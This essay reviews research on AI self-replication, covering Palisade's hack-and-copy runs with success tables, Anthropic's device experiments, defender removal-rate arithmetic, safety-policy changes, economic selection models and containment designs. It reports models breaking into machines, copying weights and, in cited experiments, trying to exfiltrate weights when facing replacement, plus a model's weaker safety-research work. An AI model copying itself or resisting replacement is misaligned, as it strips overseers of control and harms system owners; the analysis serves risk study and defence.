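Black and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the steps involved and were improving rapidly. Given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 families. This standard is generous because a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

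RepliBench also tested each part of copying separately, so a model could do well on the tests and still fail to copy itself. If copying took eight steps and a model completed each one 80% of the time, it would complete all eight in only 17% of attempts.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could carry out every step of copying themselves except breaking into another computer. Two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the study, points out statistical gaps and notes that the models only had to copy themselves to a separate filesystem. In a later Fudan study, a smaller Qwen model succeeded in 70% of trials when it had direct access to the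 target. Copying is more like installing software than escaping when the model already has permission to use the target.

### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested hacking and copying together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs in which the researchers told an AI agent to break into a second machine and install a complete working model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

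| Model | Working copies, out of all runs | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 124 | 19% |
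| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 59 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models reproduced themselves in the strict sense. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed the weights of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The success rates are also uncertain because there were few runs. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 47% would fit the results.

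Claude's improvement came almost entirely from getting better at moving the weights and running them after it had taken control of the target. Opus 4 took full control in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8 and got a copy working in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, and got 29 copies working. Installing a large model on an unfamiliar server is ordinary engineering work, and AI companies want their models to be good at it. They could hardly limit this skill without making their products worse.

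The copies could also make further copies. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen succeeded in 9% of runs when a copy attacked a second target and in 6% when the next copy attacked a third. The model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third target, but the refusals were inconsistent, and retraining can remove them.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy could have continued. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's view that such a spread would be a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down. A court in one country can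 order a cloud company to delete a copy, but the program may already be running in three other countries.

A program with a low success rate can still spread, because it can keep trying. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce another, and at 33% it would need three. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might fit into a day if the program found 17 suitable machines and nobody noticed the failures.

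Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding servers that have suitable chips, can be reached over the internet, and are weak enough to break into. In the experiment, the instructions named the target, so the model didn't have to search the internet for it. The targets were also deliberately easy. Each had one simple flaw, none of the usual defensive software, and login details stored where real websites seldom keep them.

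Either Qwen3.6 model runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. To pay that rent, a copy would need to earn about $9,000 to $18,000 a year while competing with companies that sell the services of much stronger models. Stealing computing power is therefore more plausible for a small model than renting it.

### Copies on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small models could spread without data-centre chips by running on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. This is a limited test of adaptability, but it matters because ordinary malicious software can't work out how to use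 a device that its author did not plan for.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two of the experiments in more detail. One split Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. If a copy needs 15 boxes, a million hijacked boxes would hold at most about 67,000 slow copies.

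The other experiment used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed a self-copying AI program on one of them and told it to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from Z.AI, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process, while models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

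Small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later copies. According to Nolan, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. The models' weights had not changed, so restricting further training would not prevent this kind of improvement.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think small self-copying models may be possible soon afterwards. This extrapolation relies on a simplified test. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

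Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He is right that Anthropic has not shown a small model spreading through real household devices. But Palisade's models did have to break in, and they often succeeded. Nobody has yet combined the two results by having a small model break into cheap devices, install itself on them and repeat the process.

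### What has happened outside the laboratory

Breaking into a computer is much easier than escaping from human control, and news reports often confuse them. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four kinds of event:

- *Breaking in* is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system.
- *Breaking out* is getting past the limits of an environment meant to contain the AI.
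- *Full escape* would leave an AI running where its developer could no longer switch it off.
- *Insider infiltration* would have an AI working against an organisation from within.

In October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had both happened, while full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical. In the testing incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, OpenAI's models broke out and broke in. Anthropic's models broke in without having to break out because, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains, the test environment was already connected to the internet. Neither company reported a model setting up a lasting copy of itself elsewhere.

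A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argues that people had told the models to reach an objective, relaxed the usual controls, and underestimated what the models could do. The expert takes the models' ability to chain several flaws together seriously, but sees no evidence that they independently chose to escape. This is a fair reading of motive, but it is less reassuring about control, because a program that spreads while pursuing an assigned task is as hard to remove as one that spreads in order to survive.

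The evidence on whether models would copy themselves unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite several experiments:

- Over half of the models in one set of tests tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.
- In another set, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that developers planned to replace them.
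- Claude 3 Opus took staged opportunities to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the comparison trials.

All three experiments gave the models a reason to copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts, although the success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

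A program can also spread because a person wants it to. Palisade explicitly told the AI to replicate, and a criminal gang or a state releasing a self-copying program would realistically do the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate misuse than about an AI acting on its own.

### How quickly defenders would have to work

The earlier model of machine numbers can show what removal would require. Zhou and Freeman say only that a program spreading through small devices might double in "days". Suppose it doubles every three days, after allowing for copies that disappear because owners unplug or replace their devices. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. To keep it level, defenders must remove an extra share s of the copies each day, where

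1.26 × (1 − s) = 1

This gives s = 0.21, so defenders must remove more than about 21% of the copies a day for the number to fall.

| Doubling time | Extra share defenders must remove each day to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
| 3 days | 21% |
| 1 week | 9% |
| 1 month | 2% |

If the number of copies would otherwise double every three days, removing 30% of them a day would halve their number about every five and a half days. Removing 10% a day would only slow the growth to a doubling about every five and a half days.

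The same percentage requires far more work as the copies multiply. With 1,000 copies, defenders must clean about 210 computers a day. A month later, with about a million copies, they would have to clean about 210,000 a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a program that doubled every three days would multiply tenfold before anyone started removing it.

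Growth would also slow as the program ran out of computers. Let M be the number of computers it can break into and run on, g its daily growth rate when most of them are still free, and x the extra daily removal rate. When N computers already hold copies, only a share 1 − N/M of the attempts reach a free one. The population stops growing when g(1 − N/M) = x, so

N = M(1 − x/g)

A three-day doubling time makes g about 0.23. With a million suitable computers and x = 0.1, the number of copies would level off at about 570,000. If owners had secured half the computers beforehand, M would fall to 500,000, and g would also halve if the program searched at random, because it would take twice as long to find each suitable computer. The population would then level off at about 67,000. Securing computers in advance here reduces the population by a larger proportion than the share of computers secured,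 because it both removes places to run and slows the spread among those that remain.

Fixing the weakness that let the software in stops it from taking over a cleaned computer again. At its peak in 2016, the Mirai worm controlled about 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the worm often returned within minutes if the owner kept the factory password.

Defenders could halt many older worms by fixing the flaw they used. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm whose AI devises a different attack for each target, so fixing one flaw would reduce M, but not to zero. The worm runs open-weight models on the computers it has taken over, so its victims supply the computing power.

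Cutting a program off from its creators is another common defence. Security companies largely did this to Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in late 2008. The worm did little afterwards, but it was still on about 400,000 computers in 2015. An AI program that carries its own model doesn't need anyone to send it instructions, so cutting it off would not make it harmless in the same way.

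Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that full attacks succeeded roughly 37% of the time in an experiment with an AI worm. Clark suggests that people may need to release defensive AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. Such agents might be fast enough to meet the removal rates in the table, but they would have to enter computers without the owners' permission.

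The FBI set a small precedent for this kind of defense in April 2021, when, with a court's permission, it deleted malicious programs from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners. It did not fix the flaws that had let the intruders in. AI defenders could both delete the programs and fix the flaws, but a mistake could damage a hospital's computers or a factory's controls. Their creators would need to be able to stop them too.

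### Reasons for calm

Several security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* think self-copying AI is not yet an urgent danger. They point out that language models are huge compared with ordinary worms, and that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network should produce suspicious traffic. They worry more about human attackers who use AI.

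The size argument is very strong for the most capable models. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At that ratio, 5 trillion parameters would need about 5,000 gigabytes. Just holding them in memory would take more than 60 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together would rent for about $160 to $250 an hour at the prices Palisade gives. A stolen copy could run only in a fairly large data centre, whose owner would probably notice so many expensive chips in use.

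File size does much less to slow the copying of small models. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about 13 hours to send 119 gigabytes, but only an hour to send a 9-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, so defenders there could mistake a copy for normal business.

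The best current defence against self-copying AI is that models capable enough to spread need scarce hardware, while models that run on common hardware still make too many mistakes. Both conditions are weakening as open-weight models catch up with closed ones and better algorithms let smaller models do more.

### Self-replication in company safety rules

Air and colleagues trace how two leading companies gave models' ability to copy themselves less weight in their release rules as models became better at it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally said that a model capable of autonomous replication would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. The 2024 version made this ability a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework moved self-replication from the tracked risks to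 a research category, so it no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

There is a reasonable case for the changes. Claude and GPT normally have no access to their own weights, so they cannot copy themselves, however skilled they are. The companies can also address much of the danger with rules on hacking ability and weight security. But Opus 4.6's results show that a closed model can be very good at spreading an open one, and a rule that covers only theft of the company's own weights would miss this.

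Restoring the old thresholds would leave most of the problem unsolved. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do not bind Alibaba or Z.AI, which let anyone download Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, respectively. A self-replication test could help prevent this kind of spread only if the developer ran it before publishing the weights and was prepared to withhold them if the model succeeded.

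## Whether buyers and competing firms would stop using machines that favour their own kind

Customers decide which of the machines that developers release are worth buying. A machine that uses its owner's electricity to make more machines like itself, instead of the goods its owner wanted, looks like a bad purchase. Firms that bought such machines should lose money to firms that didn't, so the design should disappear even without a law against it.

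Ely and Szentes (2024) test this reasoning in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* with a mathematical model of an economy. In the model, buyers can eliminate machines that favour their own kind if they know exactly what each machine's software does. But if buyers' information is slightly imperfect, machines eventually make only machines and people consume nothing.

### An economy of machines that make machines

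The model has three goods: hardware, electricity, and a consumption good that stands for everything people want. Each firm runs one unit of hardware. A firm that uses e units of electricity produces f(e) units of output, and each unit of output can become either new hardware or consumption goods. The total supply of electricity is 1. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so each machine must make one replacement to keep the stock constant.

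Each machine's software has a setting, h. The machine turns its first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumption goods. It copies its software, including the setting, onto every machine it makes. People still control the electricity and can unplug any machine, which Ely and Szentes regard as a best case for humans.

The ideal setting is h = 1, because the machine then replaces itself once and people get everything else. As an invented example, let f(e) = 4e/(1 + e), and count machines in millions.

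| | Machines | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | People's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine has h = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Machines make only machines | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The second economy has three times as many machines and produces more in total. But each machine gets so little electricity that it can only replace itself.

An *equilibrium* is a set of prices and production plans at which supply equals demand and no firm can profit by changing its plan. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a few machines with a different setting, perhaps from a copying error, cannot multiply faster than the ordinary ones.

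### When buyers can read the software

If buyers know every machine's setting, machines with different settings can sell at different prices. Theorem 1 shows that a stable equilibrium then exists in which people consume as much as possible. Machines with h up to 1 sell for 1, the same price as a unit of consumption goods, while machines with h above 1 sell for nothing.

In the example, electricity costs 1 per unit. A firm with an ordinary machine pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity, then sells one new machine and one unit of consumption goods for 1 each, so it breaks even. A firm that got a machine with h = 1.5 for free would still pay 1 for electricity, and would make 1.5 worthless machines and half a unit of consumption goods, which would sell for 0.5. The firm would lose 0.5 by running the machine, so it would leave it unplugged, and the variant would die out.

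Transparency makes these prices possible but does not guarantee them. If every machine sold for 1, the firm with the h = 1.5 machine would pay 2 in total and earn 2, so it would have no reason to unplug the machine. The variant would spread even though everyone could read its software.

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines must sell at the same price, and the variant spreads in the same way. Theorem 2 shows that the only stable equilibrium is then the one without consumption.

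### Why small deviations get through

In the intermediate case, which is the most realistic, a firm sees a reading of how many machines a machine's parent made before deciding whether to buy it. The reading equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. An ordinary parent makes one machine, so its reading falls between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers treat any reading in that range as normal, because in equilibrium every machine is normal. They notice a variant that makes too many copies only if its reading is above 1 + a.

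Suppose they respond as harshly as possible, by destroying every machine with an abnormal reading. The variant's numbers still grow in each generation by a factor of at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(z) is the probability that the error is no greater than z. The formula multiplies the number of copies by the chance that they pass as normal. Equation 9 in the paper gives the rate at which this product changes as h rises:

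G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

The function g measures how common errors of a given size are. When h is just above 1, G is almost 1, because such a small deviation nearly always passes, and g is almost 0, because Ely and Szentes assume that errors become vanishingly rare near the maximum. The expression is therefore close to 1, so a machine gains almost the full benefit of a little extra copying and hardly ever gets caught.

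According to Theorem 3, some slightly self-promoting machine can always invade the efficient economy, however small a is, and the only stable equilibrium has no consumption.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that a machine making a fraction x more copies than normal has a reproductive advantage of x and a market penalty of 10x². These numbers are invented, but the formula gives roughly this penalty if a is about 0.22 and errors become steadily rarer toward both ends of the range.

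| Extra copies (x) | Market penalty (10x²) | Net growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | +0.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | +2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −20% |

A deviation of 0.01 spreads, while one of 0.2 soon disappears. More accurate readings would lower the threshold above which deviations fail, but would not remove it. For example, with a penalty of 1,000x², a deviation of 0.01 would fail, but one of 0.0005 would still spread.

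A 1% deviation could reduce consumption to zero because each machine makes its copies before it makes anything for people. If every machine had h = 1.01, their number would rise by 1% a generation while they had electricity left for consumption goods, and would stop rising only when each had just enough to make one copy. Ely and Szentes compare the equilibria and don't model this path, so their result doesn't show how long the decline would take.

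### How much the result depends on its assumptions

In the toy calculation, the fastest-spreading variant gains 2.5% a generation. If it started as one machine in a million, it would need about 560 generations to match the number of ordinary machines. That is 560 years for robots that reproduce once a year, but only about a year and a half for software that copies itself daily. With the stricter penalty of 1,000x², even the daily copier would need about 150 years. Better monitoring could therefore be well worth having, although in the model it only delays the outcome.

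The theorem also depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose a reading is never wrong by more than 0.1, and every error up to that size is equally likely. A machine making 1% too many copies then has a 5% chance of giving an abnormal reading. If buyers reject every machine that gives one, the variant loses more than it gains and dies out. So buyers can sometimes eliminate a variant even with imperfect measurements, although many real measurements do have errors of the kind that Ely and Szentes assume.

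Another doubtful assumption is that small variations will arise. Computers can copy software exactly, and a fingerprint of the code can reveal a single changed digit even if nobody understands what the code does. A buyer who accepted only approved fingerprints would catch a small deviation as easily as a large one. But this check doesn't help if the approved version already favours its own kind slightly, and a machine that keeps learning would soon stop matching its fingerprint.

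Finally, the model has no regulator, and buyers have no reason to act as one. If a machine's reading is suspicious but possible for a normal machine, the machine is probably normal and still worth buying. A firm that rejects it bears the whole cost of doing so, even though the harm from letting a rare variant spread falls on everyone.

### Institutions that would change the result

A public inspector could accept that loss. Suppose the inspector in the toy economy scrapped the 5% of machines with the highest readings, even though most of them were normal. Machines making 1% too many copies would lose slightly more to scrapping than they gained from the extra copies, so they would slowly disappear. Ordinary machines would have to make about 1.05 copies each to replace those scrapped, and people would consume about 5% less.

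Sellers could also help, since a firm that sells machines presumably knows how many it has made, even if its customers see only a noisy reading of that number. If the law made the firm liable for selling the extra copies, it would have a reason to stop the machine that made them.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests adapting institutions that people already use to trade with strangers, including registration, records of past behaviour, licensing and approval before sale. Records would be effective in the toy economy because random errors average out. The average of 1,000 readings from machines with the same software would typically be wrong by only about 0.003, so a 1% deviation would stand out. Regulators could then order a recall, as they do for cars.

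Hadfield and Koh also point out that nobody has yet built a registration system for AI agents, and that some agents might erase or falsify their records. They add that courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not foresee, so an owner who gives an agent only a general instruction to make money might not be liable for the harm it causes. One alternative is to let agents own assets that a court could seize. Victims could then sue the agent, but a self-promoting machine could also use those assets to promote itself.

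These remedies work best when inspectors can count what they are trying to limit. They can easily count robots, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an AI shopping agent sent 1% more business than it should to companies that used the same AI model. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents of the same type might work better together, so a firm could have a good reason to buy more of the type it already had. If AI agents do the buying, people can no longer rely on the buyer's judgment as an independent check on those agents.

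### Natural selection or domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a broader argument that does not depend on prices. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies customise them in different ways, build new ones from old ones, and copy whichever sell best.

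Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI whose behaviour spreads its own design at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. An AI that becomes essential to a power grid is also harder to switch off, so it lasts longer. Selection could work very fast, since a new generation of AI might take minutes instead of decades.

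In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the best reply, arguing that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. These conditions also hold for farm animals, but farmers choose which animals breed and have often chosen docile ones. Developers similarly choose which AI systems to continue. They also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection usually works through small changes inherited from parents.

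Boudry and Friederich add that fierce competition need not favour selfishness. They compare AI with aviation, where airlines compete hard yet flying has become much safer, partly because everyone notices a crash.

The argument that buyers and competing firms would stop using such machines works well for faults that buyers can see, but less well for the small or hidden deviations in Ely and Szentes' model. Dog breeders had complete control over which dogs mated, yet selecting for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's poorer work on safety research did not show up in the hacking test it passed.

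Hendrycks and his critics, Boudry and Friederich, partly agree. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this kind of selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI would pose a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Domestication reasonably describes Claude and GPT, whose developers decide which versions survive, but not a program that spreads by breaking into computers, because that program doesn't depend on buyers.

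### Buyers with less to spend

Even well-informed buyers have little influence if they have little money. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI rebelling. These systems serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to give people what they want.

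Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI replaced workers, most consumers would lose their main source of income. People could lose influence even if they grew richer. For example, if consumer spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, consumers' share of spending would fall from 70% to 14%. A boycott would then matter much less to most companies, and a strike might not matter at all.

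Companies might keep using these machines even if they foresaw the consequences. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that each firm keeps all the savings from automation, while most of the lost demand falls on its rivals. Suppose there are five equal firms, and replacing a worker saves a firm $10 but costs the industry $30 in lost profit. The firm bears only $6 of that loss, so it gains $4. If all five firms replace a worker, each saves $10 but loses $30.

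Governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments must pass such a tax before they lose the incentive. Norway is some evidence that timing matters, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

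Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and measuring AI's share of the economy. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies will try harder to evade a limit the more money it costs them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the argument leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. All the feedback loops in the argument make the problem worse, but societies also respond with strikes, political movements and new laws. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, and the European Union, for example, may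 protect workers better than the United States.

Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to stay passive, but resistance does not always work. In his examples, the Luddites failed to stop the looms, while the screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed them to write. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about a time when employers no longer need people and governments could use AI to detect a protest before it began. Resistance would therefore have to succeed early and produce rules that lasted after workers had lost their bargaining power.

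### Whether restraint can last

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of a race in which being first brings enormous rewards. As more firms enter, each shifts resources from safety to speed, and harmful outcomes become more likely. The firms might all prefer a slower race, but none can slow it alone. This weakens the idea that customers can discipline a bad supplier by switching to another, because the extra suppliers that give customers a choice also make the race more dangerous.

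Binder made a similar argument about countries in his interview with Forethought on why competition makes restraint unstable. In his essay, he accepts that regulation will slow the spread of robots but doubts that it can stop them. If one American state bans robot factories, they will move to another state. If the United States bans them, China can build a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the machines. Binder expects that some country would allow them, because doing so could make it vastly richer within a few years.

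The last step of this argument is the weakest. Many countries might want robot factories, but few could build them without chips from the United States, China or a handful of American allies. An agreement among those suppliers could therefore hold back many countries that never signed it. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or more countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today, partly because the necessary uranium or plutonium is hard to make. But unlike a bomb, a robot factory could pay for itself, so countries would be more tempted to break an agreement on robots.

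Countries may also have a selfish reason for restraint. In Ely and Szentes' model, a country that welcomed self-promoting machines could end up with the most machines and nothing for its people to consume. Its government would therefore gain from inspecting the machines even if no rival did the same. But a government preparing for war might care more about the size of its arsenal than about its citizens' consumption, and could mistake rapid growth in the number of machines for success. By the time it noticed that fewer and fewer were doing the work it had ordered, it might depend on them for its defence.

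## Designing machines that cannot reproduce without their makers

A designer could build machines that can't reproduce without something only the maker supplies. This could spare buyers and inspectors some of the work of finding machines that copy themselves too much. Engineers have proposed many such designs, and biologists have tested similar designs in bacteria and insects.

### Machines that hold no plan of themselves

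Von Neumann's constructor carried a description of itself, as living cells do. Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine can reproduce without carrying one. In the *broadcast architecture*, a central computer keeps the plan and sends instructions one step at a time. Each constructor (the part that does the building) carries out a step and waits for the next. Freitas and Merkle had microscopic machines in mind, which could receive instructions as pressure pulses, but a factory robot could receive them by radio or cable.

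On its own, a constructor can make simple movements, such as gripping a part or turning an arm, but it has no record of the sequence of movements that would produce another constructor. Similarly, a cell's nucleus keeps the DNA and sends short working copies of it to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins but don't store the instructions.

If the signal stops, every constructor stops building and leaves any unfinished copies incomplete. In the earlier model of machine numbers, b falls to zero at once. Existing machines may carry on with other work until they wear out, unless they need the signal for that too. A chip with an expiring licence also stops when its link breaks. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories by contrast go on using up the planet's minerals after a war because the survivors can't get a message through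 to them.

Copying the signal is a more serious problem. The instructions sent over one full cycle of reproduction form a complete plan, and anyone who records them could replay them from another transmitter. Encryption hides their meaning from eavesdroppers, but a constructor might still obey an old recording. To prevent this, the maker could number each message and have the constructors reject any number they had already received. The robots could also record the instructions themselves. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, notes that even the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, has a gigabyte of memory. A robot clever enough to be useful would probably have enough memory to store its own plan.

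A forged signal could make the constructors build something else, or build copies for a thief. Freitas and Merkle ask whether a machine will accept only plans digitally signed by an outside agency, whether it reports each copy it makes, and whether it resists tampering. Tamper resistance matters most because a replacement controller could skip the signature check, as it could with signed updates.

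Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture "inherently safe", particularly when the central computer is large and people control it directly. If an AI ran that computer, the constructors would be just as dependent, but on the AI instead of people.

### Other built-in limits

Freitas and Merkle recommend combining the broadcast architecture with dependence on outside parts, preferably ones that don't exist in nature. They would also keep reproduction inside a controlled factory and let only simpler products leave it. For example, a medical device that works inside the body doesn't need to copy itself there.

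A designer can also limit the number of generations. Suppose each machine builds two copies and passes on a counter that is one lower than its own. A machine whose counter started at ten would have 2,046 descendants, and then the line would end. But if anyone reset the counter in a single machine, that machine could start another line of the same size.

Sitaker suggests simpler methods. A person could carry each batch of finished parts from the robot that makes them to the robot that assembles them, or fit a fuse in every new machine. Another method uses two types of robot, each able to build only the other type. An owner who runs one type at a time gets plenty of robots without exponential growth.

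These ideas went into guidelines that the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, began drafting at a workshop in California in 1999. They covered molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products molecule by molecule. Nobody had built such machines. The guidelines say that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment", according to Freitas and Merkle, who helped write them. They also recommend termination dates, records of every copy, and encryption of any plan a machine carries, so that a copying error scrambles the plan.

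Suitable encryption of the plan prevents copying errors from causing small inherited changes. If a copying error in an unencrypted plan changed a wheel from 40 to 41 millimetres, the new machine would probably work and pass the change on. With encryption, such an error would turn the plan into nonsense, and the new machine would never run. The slight deviations that spread in Ely and Szentes' model therefore could not start as copying errors, but they could still be present in the original design.

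The Foresight guidelines were voluntary, like the rules on genetic engineering that American biologists had adopted in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed even though they didn't have to. The nanotechnology company Zyvex endorsed the Foresight guidelines in 2000, and they influenced a bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2003. That bill called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. The final law provided only for a study of molecular self-assembly, a much narrower subject.

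### Factories that do not copy themselves

Eric Drexler, who founded the Foresight Institute, warned in 1986 that tiny runaway replicators might consume the living world, but he later came to think this "grey goo" had become a distraction. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) argues that machines that don't reproduce are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. He pictures a desktop factory about as mobile as a printer. Nobody would then have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He considers the chief danger to be deliberate uses of the technology in a world of economic and military competition.

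This is a good argument against building free-living replicators for ordinary production. It is weaker as an argument about control, because a whole economy can reproduce even if no single machine in it can, as in Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion. Preventing individual machines from reproducing would not slow that growth. People would have to keep control of some step in the whole network.

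### Bacteria that need an artificial nutrient

Biologists have measured how often living things escape a built-in dependence. In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015) made the gut bacterium *E. coli* depend on an amino acid that does not occur in nature. They started with a strain in which one of the genetic code's "stop" signals was free for a new use and reassigned it to the artificial amino acid. Then they redesigned essential enzymes to hold the amino acid in their cores. Without it, these enzymes fail to fold properly and the cell stops growing.

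Early versions of the bacteria could sometimes grow without the amino acid. One strain with two redesigned enzymes showed no growth without it for three days, but colonies appeared between days four and seven. In all three escapees that the researchers sequenced, a mutation had disabled the machinery for destroying badly folded proteins, a part of the cell the designers had not redesigned. The faulty enzymes then lasted long enough to function partially, which let the cells grow.

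Mandell and colleagues closed this route and found no escapees in 14 days. Their test could have detected one in about 450 billion cells.

Other designs have given much weaker results. The bacterium in *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* makes a toxin and needs an artificial amino acid to make the antidote. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes 18 strains that need theophylline, an asthma drug. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* applies the artificial amino acid method to yeast.

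| Organism and what it needs | Escape rate |
|---|---|
| *E. coli*, artificial amino acid to make an antidote | 1 per 71,000 cell divisions |
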